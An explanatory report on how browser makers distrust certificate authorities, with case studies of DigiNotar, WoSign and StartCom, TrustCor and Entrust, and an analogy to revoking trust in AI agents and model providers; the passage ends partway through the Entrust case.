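# Revoking trust in AI agents and model providers: lessons from certificate authority distrust

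## Who can withdraw trust on the web, and what the AI equivalents are

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that issues certificates, which are signed files stating that a cryptographic key belongs to a named party, usually a website. Browsers use certificates to tell a real bank's website from an impostor's copy. The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which CAs their software trusts, and they occasionally remove one. They removed DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in 2011 after attackers used its systems to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. WoSign, StartCom, Symantec and Entrust have each since lost the trust of one or more browser makers.

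People who deal with AI agents now face a similar decision. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools or online services, such as booking a flight or changing a company's records. To get access to those services, it has to present some kind of credential. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that deployed and configured it, and a provider, the company that developed the model. Any of the three could turn out not to deserve the trust others have placed in it. On the web, trust has had to be withdrawn publicly, repeatedly and at scale, and a single visit to a website shows how the parts of the web's trust system fit together.

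### How a browser checks a certificate

Suppose a customer types in a bank's web address. The bank's server answers with two certificates. The site certificate holds the bank's domain name and a public key. The intermediate certificate holds the public key used to check the certificate authority's (CA's) day-to-day signatures. Each certificate carries a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make and anyone with the matching public key can check.

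The browser works upwards from the bottom. It confirms that the name in the site certificate matches the address and that the certificate has not expired. With the public key from the intermediate certificate, it checks the signature on the site certificate. With the public key from the CA's root certificate, it checks the signature on the intermediate. There the climb ends, because nothing stands above a root: the CA signed it with its own key. The browser accepts the root only if it appears in the root store, a list that came with the browser or the operating system. The server also has to sign part of the opening exchange with the bank's private key, so a thief gains nothing by copying the certificate, which is public anyway. If one of these steps fails, the customer sees a warning page. (Some browsers also demand proof that a public log has recorded the certificate, and some check whether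 the CA has cancelled it.)

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, requires CAs to sign customers' certificates with an intermediate key rather than directly with a root. This lets a CA keep the root key offline and use it only rarely. If an intermediate key can no longer be trusted, the CA can replace it without asking every browser maker to change its list of trusted roots.

Every step of this is mathematical except the last, which is a lookup in a list that some company maintains. The customer also learns rather little from it. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements*, when a CA issues a certificate to a domain name alone, it confirms only that the applicant registered or controls the domain. A fraudster who owns a lookalike domain can therefore hold a valid certificate for it.

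### Any CA can vouch for almost any site

A browser will accept a certificate for a website from any CA in its root store, even if the site's owner bought its certificate from a different CA. The DigiNotar attackers exploited this. They obtained a certificate covering every subdomain of google.com and used it to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser recounts in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. Zeltser also reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, was found in September 2025 to have issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used lookup service run by Cloudflare. Microsoft's root store included Fina, so the certificates exposed users of Edge and other Windows programs that rely on that store, but not users of software whose root store left Fina out.

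Geoff Huston of APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, concluded in an opinion piece from about 2020 that the system is only as trustworthy as its worst CA. He counted around a hundred generally trusted CAs, and an attacker needs only one. If, to use a made-up figure, each of a hundred CAs had a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and a website owner could not lower it by choosing a careful CA.

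Some measures partly limit which domains a CA can issue certificates for. Under Microsoft's *Program Requirements*, government-run CAs can issue website certificates only for their own country's government domains. A CA can restrict an intermediate to a fixed set of domain names. A domain owner can also publish a record naming the CAs allowed to issue for it, which CAs have had to check since 2017. But the CA does the checking, so the record restrains a CA that follows the rules and does little against one that attackers control.

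Huston would have preferred to put sites' keys in the domain name system itself, secured by a single key at the top, but he concedes that it may be unwise to rely on one key for the whole internet's security. That seems right, and it leaves the web with many certificate issuers that somebody needs to police.

### Who polices the issuers

The CA/Browser Forum writes the rules. It is a voluntary body of CAs and companies that make browsers and other software that relies on certificates. Its Baseline Requirements, first adopted in 2011, set out how CAs must check applicants, protect keys and cancel certificates. Members amend them by ballot. One recent amendment lowers the maximum life of a site certificate to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029.

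The CA/Browser Forum cannot enforce its own requirements. According to the opening section of its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, they bind no CA until software makers adopt and enforce them.

Auditors check whether CAs comply with the rules. Mozilla and Google both require an audit at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered, under either WebTrust, which grew out of the accounting profession, or the standards of the European telecommunications institute ETSI. An auditor can report serious failures but cannot remove a CA from a browser. An auditor's standing also depends on the software makers. Mozilla may refuse an audit from a formally qualified auditor, or make the CA pay for a new one from a different auditor. For audit periods beginning on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla will no longer accept a summary opinion alone. CAs must also obtain a detailed report on what the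 auditor tested and how, and provide it within 30 days if Mozilla asks.

The power to withdraw trust on the web is concentrated in the root programs, the teams that maintain the root stores. The four most important are Google's for Chrome, Mozilla's for Firefox, Apple's for its operating systems and Microsoft's for Windows. Their decisions also affect products beyond their own. Mozilla, for example, notes that other companies build its root store into a variety of software.

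These four hold their position because they ship the software that checks certificates, not because a statute appoints them. They decide which CAs to trust under policies they write and publish themselves. Mozilla reserves the right to disable or remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason". A CA can appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leadership, whose decision is final. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) likewise gives Google sole discretion, and it requires a CA's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of keeping it. Google measures value mainly by how much the web uses the CA's certificates, so a CA with few customers has a weak claim to its place even if it has broken no rule.

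Microsoft requires each CA to sign a contract. Under its *Security Incident Response Requirements*, Microsoft gives a CA seven days' notice before removing or blocking a certificate after a security incident. The CA can propose another course, but Microsoft need not accept it, and can act at once if it believes that a compromise affects a large number of its customers. Apple also publishes its policy, and now maintains it on GitHub.

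Because browser makers have such wide discretion, critics can complain that a handful of companies answer to nobody. Huston objects that users are exposed to whichever CAs the browser makers choose, without ever having consciously agreed to any of them. The companies have accepted some limits. Mozilla consults the public before it changes its policy, and undertakes to publicise any removal that follows from a CA's misconduct. Google accepts that no single organisation, including Google, can excuse a CA from the Baseline Requirements. But these are commitments about the companies' own conduct, and the companies could rewrite them. The better defence is practical. According to Zeltser, browser makers became the enforcers because CAs had repeatedly shown that they would not police themselves.

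### Revoking a certificate, blocking an intermediate, distrusting a CA

News reports tend to call all of these "revocation". They differ in who acts and in how much stops working.

The CA that issued a certificate is normally responsible for revoking it. The CA publishes a notice, which browsers can check, that the certificate is no longer valid even though it has not expired. Often nobody has done anything wrong. The standard reasons include a stolen key, but also a website that has closed or a certificate that a newer one has replaced. A root program can press for a revocation. If Microsoft objects to a certificate, for example, the CA has 24 hours to revoke it or request an exception, and another 24 hours to revoke it if Microsoft denies the request. But the CA still has to sign the revocation, which is a problem when the CA itself is under suspicion.

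Blocking an intermediate makes every site certificate that depends on it fail, including those with nothing wrong with them, while the CA's other intermediates keep working. The CA can do this by revoking the intermediate, or a root program can do it without the CA's consent by adding the intermediate to a blocklist.

An intermediate can chain to more than one root, because CAs sometimes issue cross-certificates, which use one CA key to certify another that already has its own hierarchy. Anyone who wants to block an intermediate therefore has to find every route from it to an accepted root. Cross-certificates can also extend trust without the root program's consent. According to an incident record on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Bugzilla (2026), Google's root program told SECOM, a Japanese CA, in August 2026 that a new cross-certificate had caused Chrome to trust intermediates run by another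 organisation, JPRS, without authorisation. Google requires three weeks' notice and its express approval before a CA extends trust to outside organisations like this. Apple (2026) included a similar approval rule in its draft policy in March 2026.

A root program can distrust a CA without the CA's cooperation. The program stops accepting the CA's root and every certificate issued under it, even though nobody has revoked those certificates. The CA may still consider them valid, and a browser with a different root list may still accept them.

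Distrust also comes in grades, and Microsoft has the clearest terms for them. "Removal" takes a root off the trusted list, but a user can still install it by hand. "Disallow" puts it on a blocklist that the user cannot override. Microsoft can also stop trusting a root for one purpose, such as authenticating websites, and keep trusting it for others. Under the mildest grade, confusingly called "NotBefore", Windows rejects certificates issued after a chosen date but still accepts older ones. Microsoft (2025) applied it to Entrust's roots, with a cut-off of 16 April 2025. Google uses a similar distrust-after date in Chrome, but an organisation can override it by explicitly trusting the root on its own machines, according to Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*.

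Mozilla grants no exceptions to the deadlines for revoking individual certificates, and warns that it may remove a CA from its root store for repeatedly missing them without good reason. Revoking thousands of faulty certificates on time is therefore part of a CA's job, even when it disrupts customers, because repeated delays could lead to a loss of trust that affects all of them.

### The same roles around an AI agent

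Zeltser argues that the web's experience applies to any system in which one party delegates trust to another, such as software repositories and third-party APIs. The web's roles correspond roughly to those for AI agents as follows.

| Role | On the web | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Presents a credential | Website | AI agent |
| Vouches for the holder | CA | Operator (for the agent) or provider (for the model): **no settled occupant** |
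| Passes on authority from above | Intermediate | Operator, or an agent that authorises further agents |
| Relies on the credential | Browser user | Service that admits agents |
| Keeps the list of accepted issuers | Root programs | **No settled occupant** |
| Writes the common rules | CA/Browser Forum | **No settled occupant** |
| Checks compliance | WebTrust and ETSI auditors | **No settled occupant** |

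The second row is unsettled because there are two plausible candidates, the operator and the provider. The operator knows what it told its agent to do and which accounts it let the agent use, while the provider knows the model, which may underlie many agents run by unrelated operators. Withdrawing trust from a provider is therefore closer to distrusting a root, whereas for an operator it resembles cutting off one branch of the trust hierarchy.

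The last three rows also have candidates among governments, standards bodies and the larger companies. None of them has a browser maker's position between the two sides of nearly every transaction, where one software update changes what millions of people's machines accept.

The first remaining question is who may revoke trust. On the web, a CA can revoke a certificate and a root program can remove the CA, and each knows the limits of its power. When an agent misbehaves, its operator, its model provider and the service it was using might each claim the decision or leave it to the others. The second question is how to make a revocation effective. A browser maker can enforce its decision through its own software. A model provider that disowns an agent, or a service that blocks one, has to notify every other service the agent might use and depends on their operators to act.

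## Proving that a trusted party has failed

A root program can remove a CA at its own discretion, but someone must first discover that the CA has failed. The CA is usually best placed to notice because it keeps the issuance records, but it also has the most to lose by disclosing the failure. In the summer of 2011, DigiNotar knew for almost six weeks that an intruder had issued certificates in its name. It didn't tell Mozilla or the Dutch government, which relied on it for public services, and the evidence that led to the company's collapse came from a Gmail user in Iran.

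### Fifty days at DigiNotar

A group of Dutch notaries set up DigiNotar in 1998. It issued ordinary website certificates and certificates for legally binding electronic signatures. It also issued certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch state's certificate scheme, which supported the citizens' login system, vehicle registration and the land registry.

The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first intrusion to 17 June 2011, when someone got into DigiNotar's public web servers. The servers that signed certificates had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder tunnelled to them through other machines, reaching them on 1 July. The intruder first tried to make false certificates the next day and first succeeded on 10 July, the date of the false Google certificate.

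DigiNotar's physical security was much stronger than its network security. Its signing servers stood in an inner room protected by a hand scanner, a PIN code and interlocking doors. But according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), the servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to every one of them. The password was weak enough to guess by brute force. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. To sign anything, the intruder also needed the CA's private keys to be active in a hardware module, which staff activated with a smartcard. DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had done this. However, some servers were signing revocation lists automatically, which required an active key.

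DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July, partly by luck. An automated test that compared issued certificates with the office records had stopped working, and when it ran again, it found certificates with no matching order. Staff revoked 128 of them that day, 129 more on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. On 28 July they found that someone at an Iranian address had been checking the status of a false certificate. They still raised no alarm, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident.

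Those three batches total 332 certificates. Fox-IT eventually identified 531, covering 53 names, and warned there could be more. The names included Facebook, Skype, Twitter and the CIA, and some imitated the roots of rival CAs. DigiNotar had missed the Google certificate that the attackers later used, because its official records had no entry for it.

Large-scale use of that certificate began on 4 August. The attacker most likely planted false answers in the servers that translate website names into internet addresses, which sent people looking for Google to an impostor's machine. Many browsers then checked with DigiNotar's status server whether the certificate was still valid. As the standard prescribed, the server returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise. It did so 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The number of addresses is only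 a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers did not make this check.

DigiNotar discovered the intrusion nine days after the first false certificate, and browser makers announced their blocks 41 days later, on 29 August. The interception began 16 days after DigiNotar's discovery, so a prompt warning could have prevented most of the harm, but only if it had led browser makers to block the whole CA, because blocking just the certificates DigiNotar knew about would have missed the one for Google.

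### How Chrome caught the Google certificate

On 28 August a user calling himself Alibo wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome had refused to open Gmail because of an invalid certificate. A browser that made only the standard checks would have accepted the certificate, since its signature was genuine and DigiNotar was in the root store. Chrome then checked the certificate's chain for any of a short list of keys that Google had built into the browser for its own sites, a technique known as key pinning. It found none of them and blocked the page. According to Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), the version of Chrome current at the time accepted only a very small subset of CAs for Gmail.

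Pinning worked here because Google made both the browser and the website, so it knew exactly which CAs the website used. Most website owners do not make a browser. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla, replying to readers of Mozilla's announcement, conceded that Google's list clearly worked but objected that building keys into a browser does not scale.

Without that inside knowledge, it is hard to tell an attack from routine maintenance. One commenter on Google's post had been using a Firefox add-on that warns when a site's certificate changes. It had warned him repeatedly about Google's sites for some weeks, and he had attributed the warnings to Google's use of different certificates on different servers. Pinning also protected only Chrome users, and several Iranians complained under the same post that American sanctions stopped them from downloading Chrome.

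Alibo also posted a copy of the certificate. Dark Reading's *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity* reports that the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike confirmed that its signature was valid. Only DigiNotar's private key could have produced that signature, so nobody had to take an anonymous forum user's word for it. Google said that DigiNotar had no authority to issue certificates for its domains, so something had gone badly wrong, although the certificate could not show whether someone had hacked, tricked or bribed DigiNotar.

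### Sparing the Dutch state's certificates

The next day, 29 August, Germany's government computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT, which contacted DigiNotar. DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate that evening. Meanwhile, van Brouwershaven (2011) had posted the certificate's serial number to Mozilla's public security list. Microsoft removed two DigiNotar roots from its trusted list. SiliconANGLE (2011) reported that Google planned to block sites with DigiNotar certificates while it investigated. Mozilla announced new versions of Firefox that would no longer trust DigiNotar's root. In *Fraudulent \*.google.com Certificate*, Nightingale (2011) explained that Mozilla was doing this because nobody knew how many false certificates there were.

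DigiNotar's American parent company, VASCO, replied on 30 August. Its statement, *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), cited an external audit which had concluded in July that DigiNotar had revoked every false certificate. In the next sentence, VASCO admitted that this conclusion was wrong. It nevertheless assured customers that DigiNotar's work for the Dutch government was "completely unaffected".

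GOVCERT also believed this. The state's certificates came from a separate DigiNotar intermediate, which chained to the Dutch state's root, and GOVCERT told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued them through an independent process. At the government's request, Mozilla left them trusted in its first update. Veditz told a reader that he had doubts, but that Mozilla had no evidence of a problem and would wait for an outside investigation. On 31 August a Dutch official was still insisting that the citizens' login system was safe, according to a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

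Fox-IT gave its first findings orally on 2 September. The intruder had gained administrator rights on the server that issued the state's certificates. Fox-IT had found no false government certificates, and the logs on that server appeared to be intact. It had found two serial numbers that matched no known certificate, but a software fault could have produced them.

Intact logs proved very little because DigiNotar kept them on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered records on other signing servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that a lack of suspicious entries did not prove that nothing had happened. They added that the intruder might have made false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, which would leave no reliable way to identify the false ones.

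The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla dropped the exemption. In Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Nightingale explained that Mozilla had removed DigiNotar completely because it had failed to notify Mozilla, the scope of the breach remained unknown, and people were using the false certificates in real attacks. He contrasted it with Comodo, another CA that had issued false certificates earlier that year. Comodo had detected the problem, contained it and reported it immediately, and Mozilla had blocked only the certificates concerned, which some readers thought too lenient. Comodo's report had listed the certificates to block, but by September nobody, including DigiNotar, could draw up such a list for DigiNotar.

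The Dutch interior minister announced at 1:15 a.m. on Saturday 3 September that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar, according to Securelist's *Why Diginotar may turn out more important than Stuxnet*. The government began running DigiNotar's certificate systems the same night. Two days later, ministers told parliament in the Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011) that DigiNotar had never informed them of the break-in. They also feared that a sudden cut-off would disrupt automatic exchanges between computers. Microsoft was by then preparing to block every DigiNotar CA, but Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*, announced that it would delay the update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request.

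The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, removed DigiNotar from its register of signature providers on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. VASCO (2011) had expected minimal damage but now estimated its losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million.

The bankruptcy trustee challenged OPTA's decision, largely by disputing the evidence. He argued that OPTA had relied on an interim report by Fox-IT, a firm DigiNotar was paying, that nobody had found a false signature certificate, and that auditors had never objected to keeping all the signing servers in one Windows domain. OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that an intruder with access to the server could have misused it at any moment, so OPTA did not need to prove that misuse had already happened. It also found that a clean audit did not show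 that the security was adequate, and that a firm beholden to DigiNotar would, if anything, have understated the problems. These answers are sound. The trustee's standard would have required proof of misuse from records that the intruder had been able to edit.

### A public record of every certificate

DigiNotar's customers and the browser makers learned of the Google certificate because the attackers chose a domain that Chrome happened to guard, and because one of their victims posted the evidence. Most of the other names on Fox-IT's list had no such protection. Certificate Transparency (CT), which Google's engineers developed in the following years, makes discovery depend much less on luck. It consists of public logs of issued certificates, and log operators may add entries but not remove them.

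Before a CA issues a certificate, it normally sends a near-final version to several logs. Each log checks that the submission leads back to a CA it recognises, but not whether the domain's owner asked for the certificate. The log is useful because it therefore records fraudulent certificates as well as honest ones. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which records the time of submission and is the operator's signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. The CA usually embeds the SCTs in the finished certificate. If an operator signs an SCT and then leaves the certificate out, the SCT is signed evidence against the operator, much as a fraudulent certificate signed with DigiNotar's key was evidence against DigiNotar.

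To let outsiders check that promise without downloading the whole log, the operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. The tree is built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in CT, that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. With eight certificates, the tree looks like this:

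```
                    root
              /              \
          H1234              H5678
         /     \            /     \
       H12     H34        H56     H78
      /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
     H1  H2  H3  H4     H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H1 and H2 are the hashes of the first two certificates, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together, and so on up to the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

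An inclusion proof can confirm that the log contains a particular certificate, such as certificate 3. The checker calculates H3 from the certificate, and the log supplies H4, H12 and H5678. Hashing H3 with H4 gives H34, hashing H12 with H34 gives H1234, and hashing H1234 with H5678 gives a root. If that root matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. A proof for a log of eight certificates needs three hashes from the log, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of a billion certificates therefore needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

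A consistency proof shows that the operator has not altered earlier entries in the log. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log held six certificates. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. To prove that the current log of eight extends the old one, the operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor hashes H1234 with H56 and checks that the result matches the saved root. The auditor then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, hashes H1234 with H5678, and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had replaced certificate 3 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed, and no single value of H1234 would produce both roots.

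The proofs show that the record is complete and unaltered, but someone still has to read it. Monitors download new entries and search them for names they care about. A domain owner who finds a certificate he never ordered can take that signed document to the root programs. Google found Symantec's unauthorised test certificates this way in 2015.

Browsers pressure CAs to log their certificates. According to Hardman's *Where Trust Bottoms Out*, modern browsers require several SCTs before they accept a certificate. If browsers had required this in 2011, they would have rejected any certificate that DigiNotar's intruder left unlogged, and Google could have spotted a logged one within about a day, more than three weeks before the mass interception began.

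### What CT leaves exposed

Certificate Transparency does not prevent misissuance. An intruder who controls a CA can still sign a false certificate, get signed certificate timestamps for it, and use it immediately, before it appears in any log. Finding the certificate does not stop the attack either, because somebody still has to revoke or block it.

Hardman, who advocates a rival system, also points out that some monitors read the logs much more closely than others. Google has the resources to watch for every certificate that bears its name, but a small dissident website may have nobody watching. The names on Fox-IT's list included several Iranian sites.

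A dishonest log operator could also keep two versions of a log and show one to the monitors and the other to the intended victims. Each version could pass its own consistency checks, so people would discover the deception only by comparing the roots they had received. Hardman reports that no scheme for comparing them has been widely adopted. One obstacle is that a browser that asks an outside auditor about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. Requiring SCTs from several logs makes the deception harder, since more than one operator would have to take part, but it also leaves browser makers to decide which logs to trust.

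The protection also covers only software that requires an SCT. An attacker who holds an unlogged certificate can avoid the browsers and use it against a mail program, a phone app or an automated service that does not check for SCTs. Such software will accept the certificate if the CA is in its root store, and monitors will not detect the certificate because it is not in the logs.

Anyone with the power to revoke trust needs evidence outside the accused party's control. The certificate authority DigiNotar kept the signing logs, the list of issued certificates and the records of who was checking them, so for 41 days it could control what everyone else knew.

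## Deciding whether a failure warrants distrust

Browser makers could easily decide to distrust DigiNotar because it had been hacked and kept silent about it. Most failures are far less dramatic, and they are common. Mozilla (2024) counted 136 open incidents between 1 January and 20 May 2024, at DigiCert, GlobalSign, Sectigo and many other CAs. If root programs removed a CA for every broken rule, the web would soon have too few CAs. They therefore have to work out which failures show that a CA no longer deserves trust.

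### What the root programs weigh

Google weighs a CA's value to users, measured mainly by how much it is used, against the risk of continuing to trust it. Google's *CABF F2F 64 Chrome Browser Update* (2025) applies this standard to roots that issue only test certificates.

Risk is harder to measure. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive* preserves the version of the policy that applied in 2024, in which Google listed four factors that matter when it evaluates an incident:

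- whether the CA understands the root causes
- whether it commits to changes that address them, with a timetable
- how it has handled past incidents, and whether it kept its promises
- how severe the effect on security was

Google did not weight these factors and said there could be others, but three of the four concern the CA's response and only one concerns the harm. Mozilla also weighs risks against benefits to its users' security.

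The emphasis on the response makes sense because a browser maker sees little of a CA's daily work. Between annual audits, incident reports provide most of the evidence (Unmitigated Risk, *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, 2025), so a careless report gives a root program reason to worry about the work it cannot see.

### From incident report to decision

A CA in Chrome's root store has to report every incident publicly on Bugzilla, even if it thinks the effects are minor. Google counts any breach of its policy as an incident, along with anything else that might affect the CA's integrity or trustworthiness.

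clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*, filed a typical report for the Spanish CA of that name. On 10 July 2026 Google told Firmaprofesional that one of its roots supported other services besides website authentication, such as timestamping, which Chrome's policy no longer allowed. Firmaprofesional published a preliminary report three days later and then a full one. It stated how many certificates the problem affected, whether it had stopped issuing them and why, what had caused the problem, and what it would do by which date. Google had sent a list of six offending intermediates, and Firmaprofesional found a seventh.

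The timeline showed that Firmaprofesional had twice confirmed to Google that it had read the policy and intended to comply, and had left three of Google's requests for comments or progress unanswered. The company traced the failure to a migration plan that nobody had turned into a schedule for meeting Chrome's deadline. That explanation is more useful than the ones Unmitigated Risk complains about, such as "we had a bug", which don't explain why the bug got through or whether another will follow.

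Anyone can question a CA about its report, and the questions come from root program staff, independent researchers and engineers at rival CAs. If problems accumulate, Mozilla may compile them in a single public list and ask the CA to respond. In Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, each entry is labeled with a letter and includes a description of the evidence, the CA's answer and Mozilla's comment. The list also records accusations that failed. For example, Mozilla cleared WoSign of blame for one false certificate because an attacker had controlled the website when WoSign checked it.

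At Mozilla, the person in charge of the CA certificates module makes the final decision. In 2016 that was Kathleen Wilson, who published a draft of her decision on WoSign and invited comments. Within half an hour, a reader noticed that it gave two conflicting cut-off dates.

### WoSign and StartCom: deception

In August 2016, the software-hosting company GitHub told Google that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). A bug had allowed applicants who proved control of one domain to add any others before submitting their order. WoSign had noticed the GitHub certificates in June 2015, the day after issuing them, and revoked them, but it did not investigate further. It fixed the bug two months later only as part of an unrelated update. A faulty certificate for a university was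 still unrevoked almost a year later.

This was a serious failure, since anyone who owned a domain could have obtained a certificate for somebody else's domain. But Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* gives more weight to accusations that WoSign denied. One concerned SHA-1, a hash algorithm that was no longer secure enough for signing certificates. CAs had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016, and browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any with a start date on or after that day. Because the CA writes the start date itself, it could evade the block by backdating certificates.

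Mozilla found 62 WoSign certificates dated Sunday 20 December 2015. The start times on certificates of this type almost always fell within working hours in China, with a break for lunch, which suggests that WoSign's staff issued them by hand. The times on the 62 were scattered across the whole day. Six of them also contained log timestamps (SCTs) 10 to 28 days later than the supposed date of issue. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of the same class with embedded SCTs, and the gap never exceeded 51 hours in the others.

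The investigators also established that WoSign had secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli CA. Company records showed that it had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015, through intermediaries in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla requires CAs to disclose changes of ownership, and WoSign had denied having one to disclose. StartCom's certificates supported the records. From mid-December 2015 their serial numbers, like WoSign's, always began with a hexadecimal digit from 1 to 6, although that digit could have been anything up to F. StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

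A certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company, linked the purchase to the backdating. Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016. The next day a log recorded a new one from StartCom, a CA that Tyro had not used before. The new certificate's start date was 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade.

WoSign at first blamed delays and a software bug for the six certificates with SCTs, and insisted that it had issued nearly all the others in 2015. It described its purchase of StartCom as an equity investment. WoSign (2016) also objected that some of the listed issues broke no rule, and Mozilla agreed in at least one case. In October WoSign admitted the backdating. SecurityWeek reported that the chief executive, who had approved the backdated certificates, had lost his post. It also reported that Qihoo 360, WoSign's largest shareholder, wanted browser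 makers to judge WoSign and StartCom separately.

On 13 October, Wilson (2016) announced in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* that she had decided Mozilla would reject certificates from either CA with a start date after 21 October. She believed WoSign had knowingly broken the SHA-1 rule and continued the deception after Mozilla asked about it directly. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of the problems. WoSign could apply again with new roots from June 2017 if it passed new audits, and StartCom could do so sooner if it proved that WoSign no longer controlled it. Google announced on 31 October that it would also distrust both CAs.

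WoSign had earlier offered to issue certificates only for the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, arguing that its users in China needed trustworthy CAs as much as its users elsewhere.

### TrustCor: suspicion without misissuance

Mozilla and Google both looked for false certificates from TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama, and found none. The case against it rested on its links to Measurement Systems, a firm that had distributed spyware to Android users inside a software kit for app developers. The researchers Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman described these links in November 2022. The two companies had the same corporate officers, and a test version of MsgSafe, TrustCor's encrypted email service, contained the spyware kit. It was the only copy of the kit the researchers had seen whose code was not disguised.

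Mozilla (2022) gave TrustCor until 22 November to answer questions about its owners and how the kit got into its app. In the same public discussion, Google added several points that it called "coincidences". For example, TrustCor's auditor had no other publicly trusted CA as a client, and it described operations in Canada, while TrustCor's own documents placed its data centres in Phoenix, Arizona.

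TrustCor's vice-president of CA operations replied that the companies had merely shared some investors, and that this had ended in 2021. She said an outside developer had added the kit without permission to an app that TrustCor never released in full. She also said that the email service and the CA used separate data centres and that a formal agreement kept investors out of the CA's operations, so she considered the company's ownership irrelevant. On her lawyers' advice, she declined to explain its corporate structure in public. Another participant vouched for TrustCor, which had helped strengthen the CA/Browser Forum's network security rules and had dealt well with four earlier incidents.

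Mozilla based its decision on facts it considered undisputed, including the shared officers, the spyware in the test app and one person running both the CA and MsgSafe. It concluded that a CA must not have such close ties to a company that distributes malware. To show its value to users, TrustCor had pointed largely to MsgSafe, which advertised end-to-end encryption but sent the text of messages to its own servers unencrypted. Mozilla therefore saw little benefit to weigh against the risk, and stopped trusting new TrustCor certificates after 30 November 2022. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2023) dates Chrome's decision to 15 December. Apple acted too, but its *Information about distrusting TrustCor Systems Certification Authorities* mentions only problems with audits.

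Nobody proved that TrustCor had misissued a certificate, but the root programs put the burden of proof on the CA. Google explained that the discussion "did not demonstrate why continued trust is justified". This is harsh, but a CA can do enormous damage with its first false certificate, and waiting for proof would mean waiting until someone had been harmed. Acting early also caused fairly little disruption, since Google found that most of TrustCor's certificates covered subdomains of just eight domains.

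TrustCor's vice-president complained of unequal treatment, writing that governments, some of them undemocratic, and defence companies also own trusted CAs. She had a point about ownership, so the spyware was important to the case because Mozilla had little other evidence beyond a list of shared officers.

### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock: a pattern of failures

Entrust is one of the oldest CAs, and the errors that began its downfall were mostly administrative. In early 2024, an alert from Ryan Dickson of Google led it to discover that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy document, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). These were extended-validation certificates, for which a CA also verifies the customer's legal identity. The missing link did not help anyone impersonate a website.

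The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates, but by 1 May it had revoked only 14,736 of them, or 55% (Mozilla, 2024). Entrust blamed its customers' circumstances and confusion over a change in the rules. It also decided not to revoke another 6,008 certificates, which were affected by misplaced text in its policy document, because it considered the conditions exceptional (Entrust, 2024).

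In a letter to the community that May, Mozilla's Ben Wilson (2024) noted that Entrust had previously issued 395 certificates with "NA" in place of a state or province, and had revoked those late too. He asked Entrust for a credible plan to restore trust, due by 7 June. Ristić (2024) reports in *Entrust in Trouble* that Entrust's first response was poorly received. He explains that technical errors matter little if they happen once or twice and the CA handles them well, but that Entrust had been making and breaking promises since 2020.

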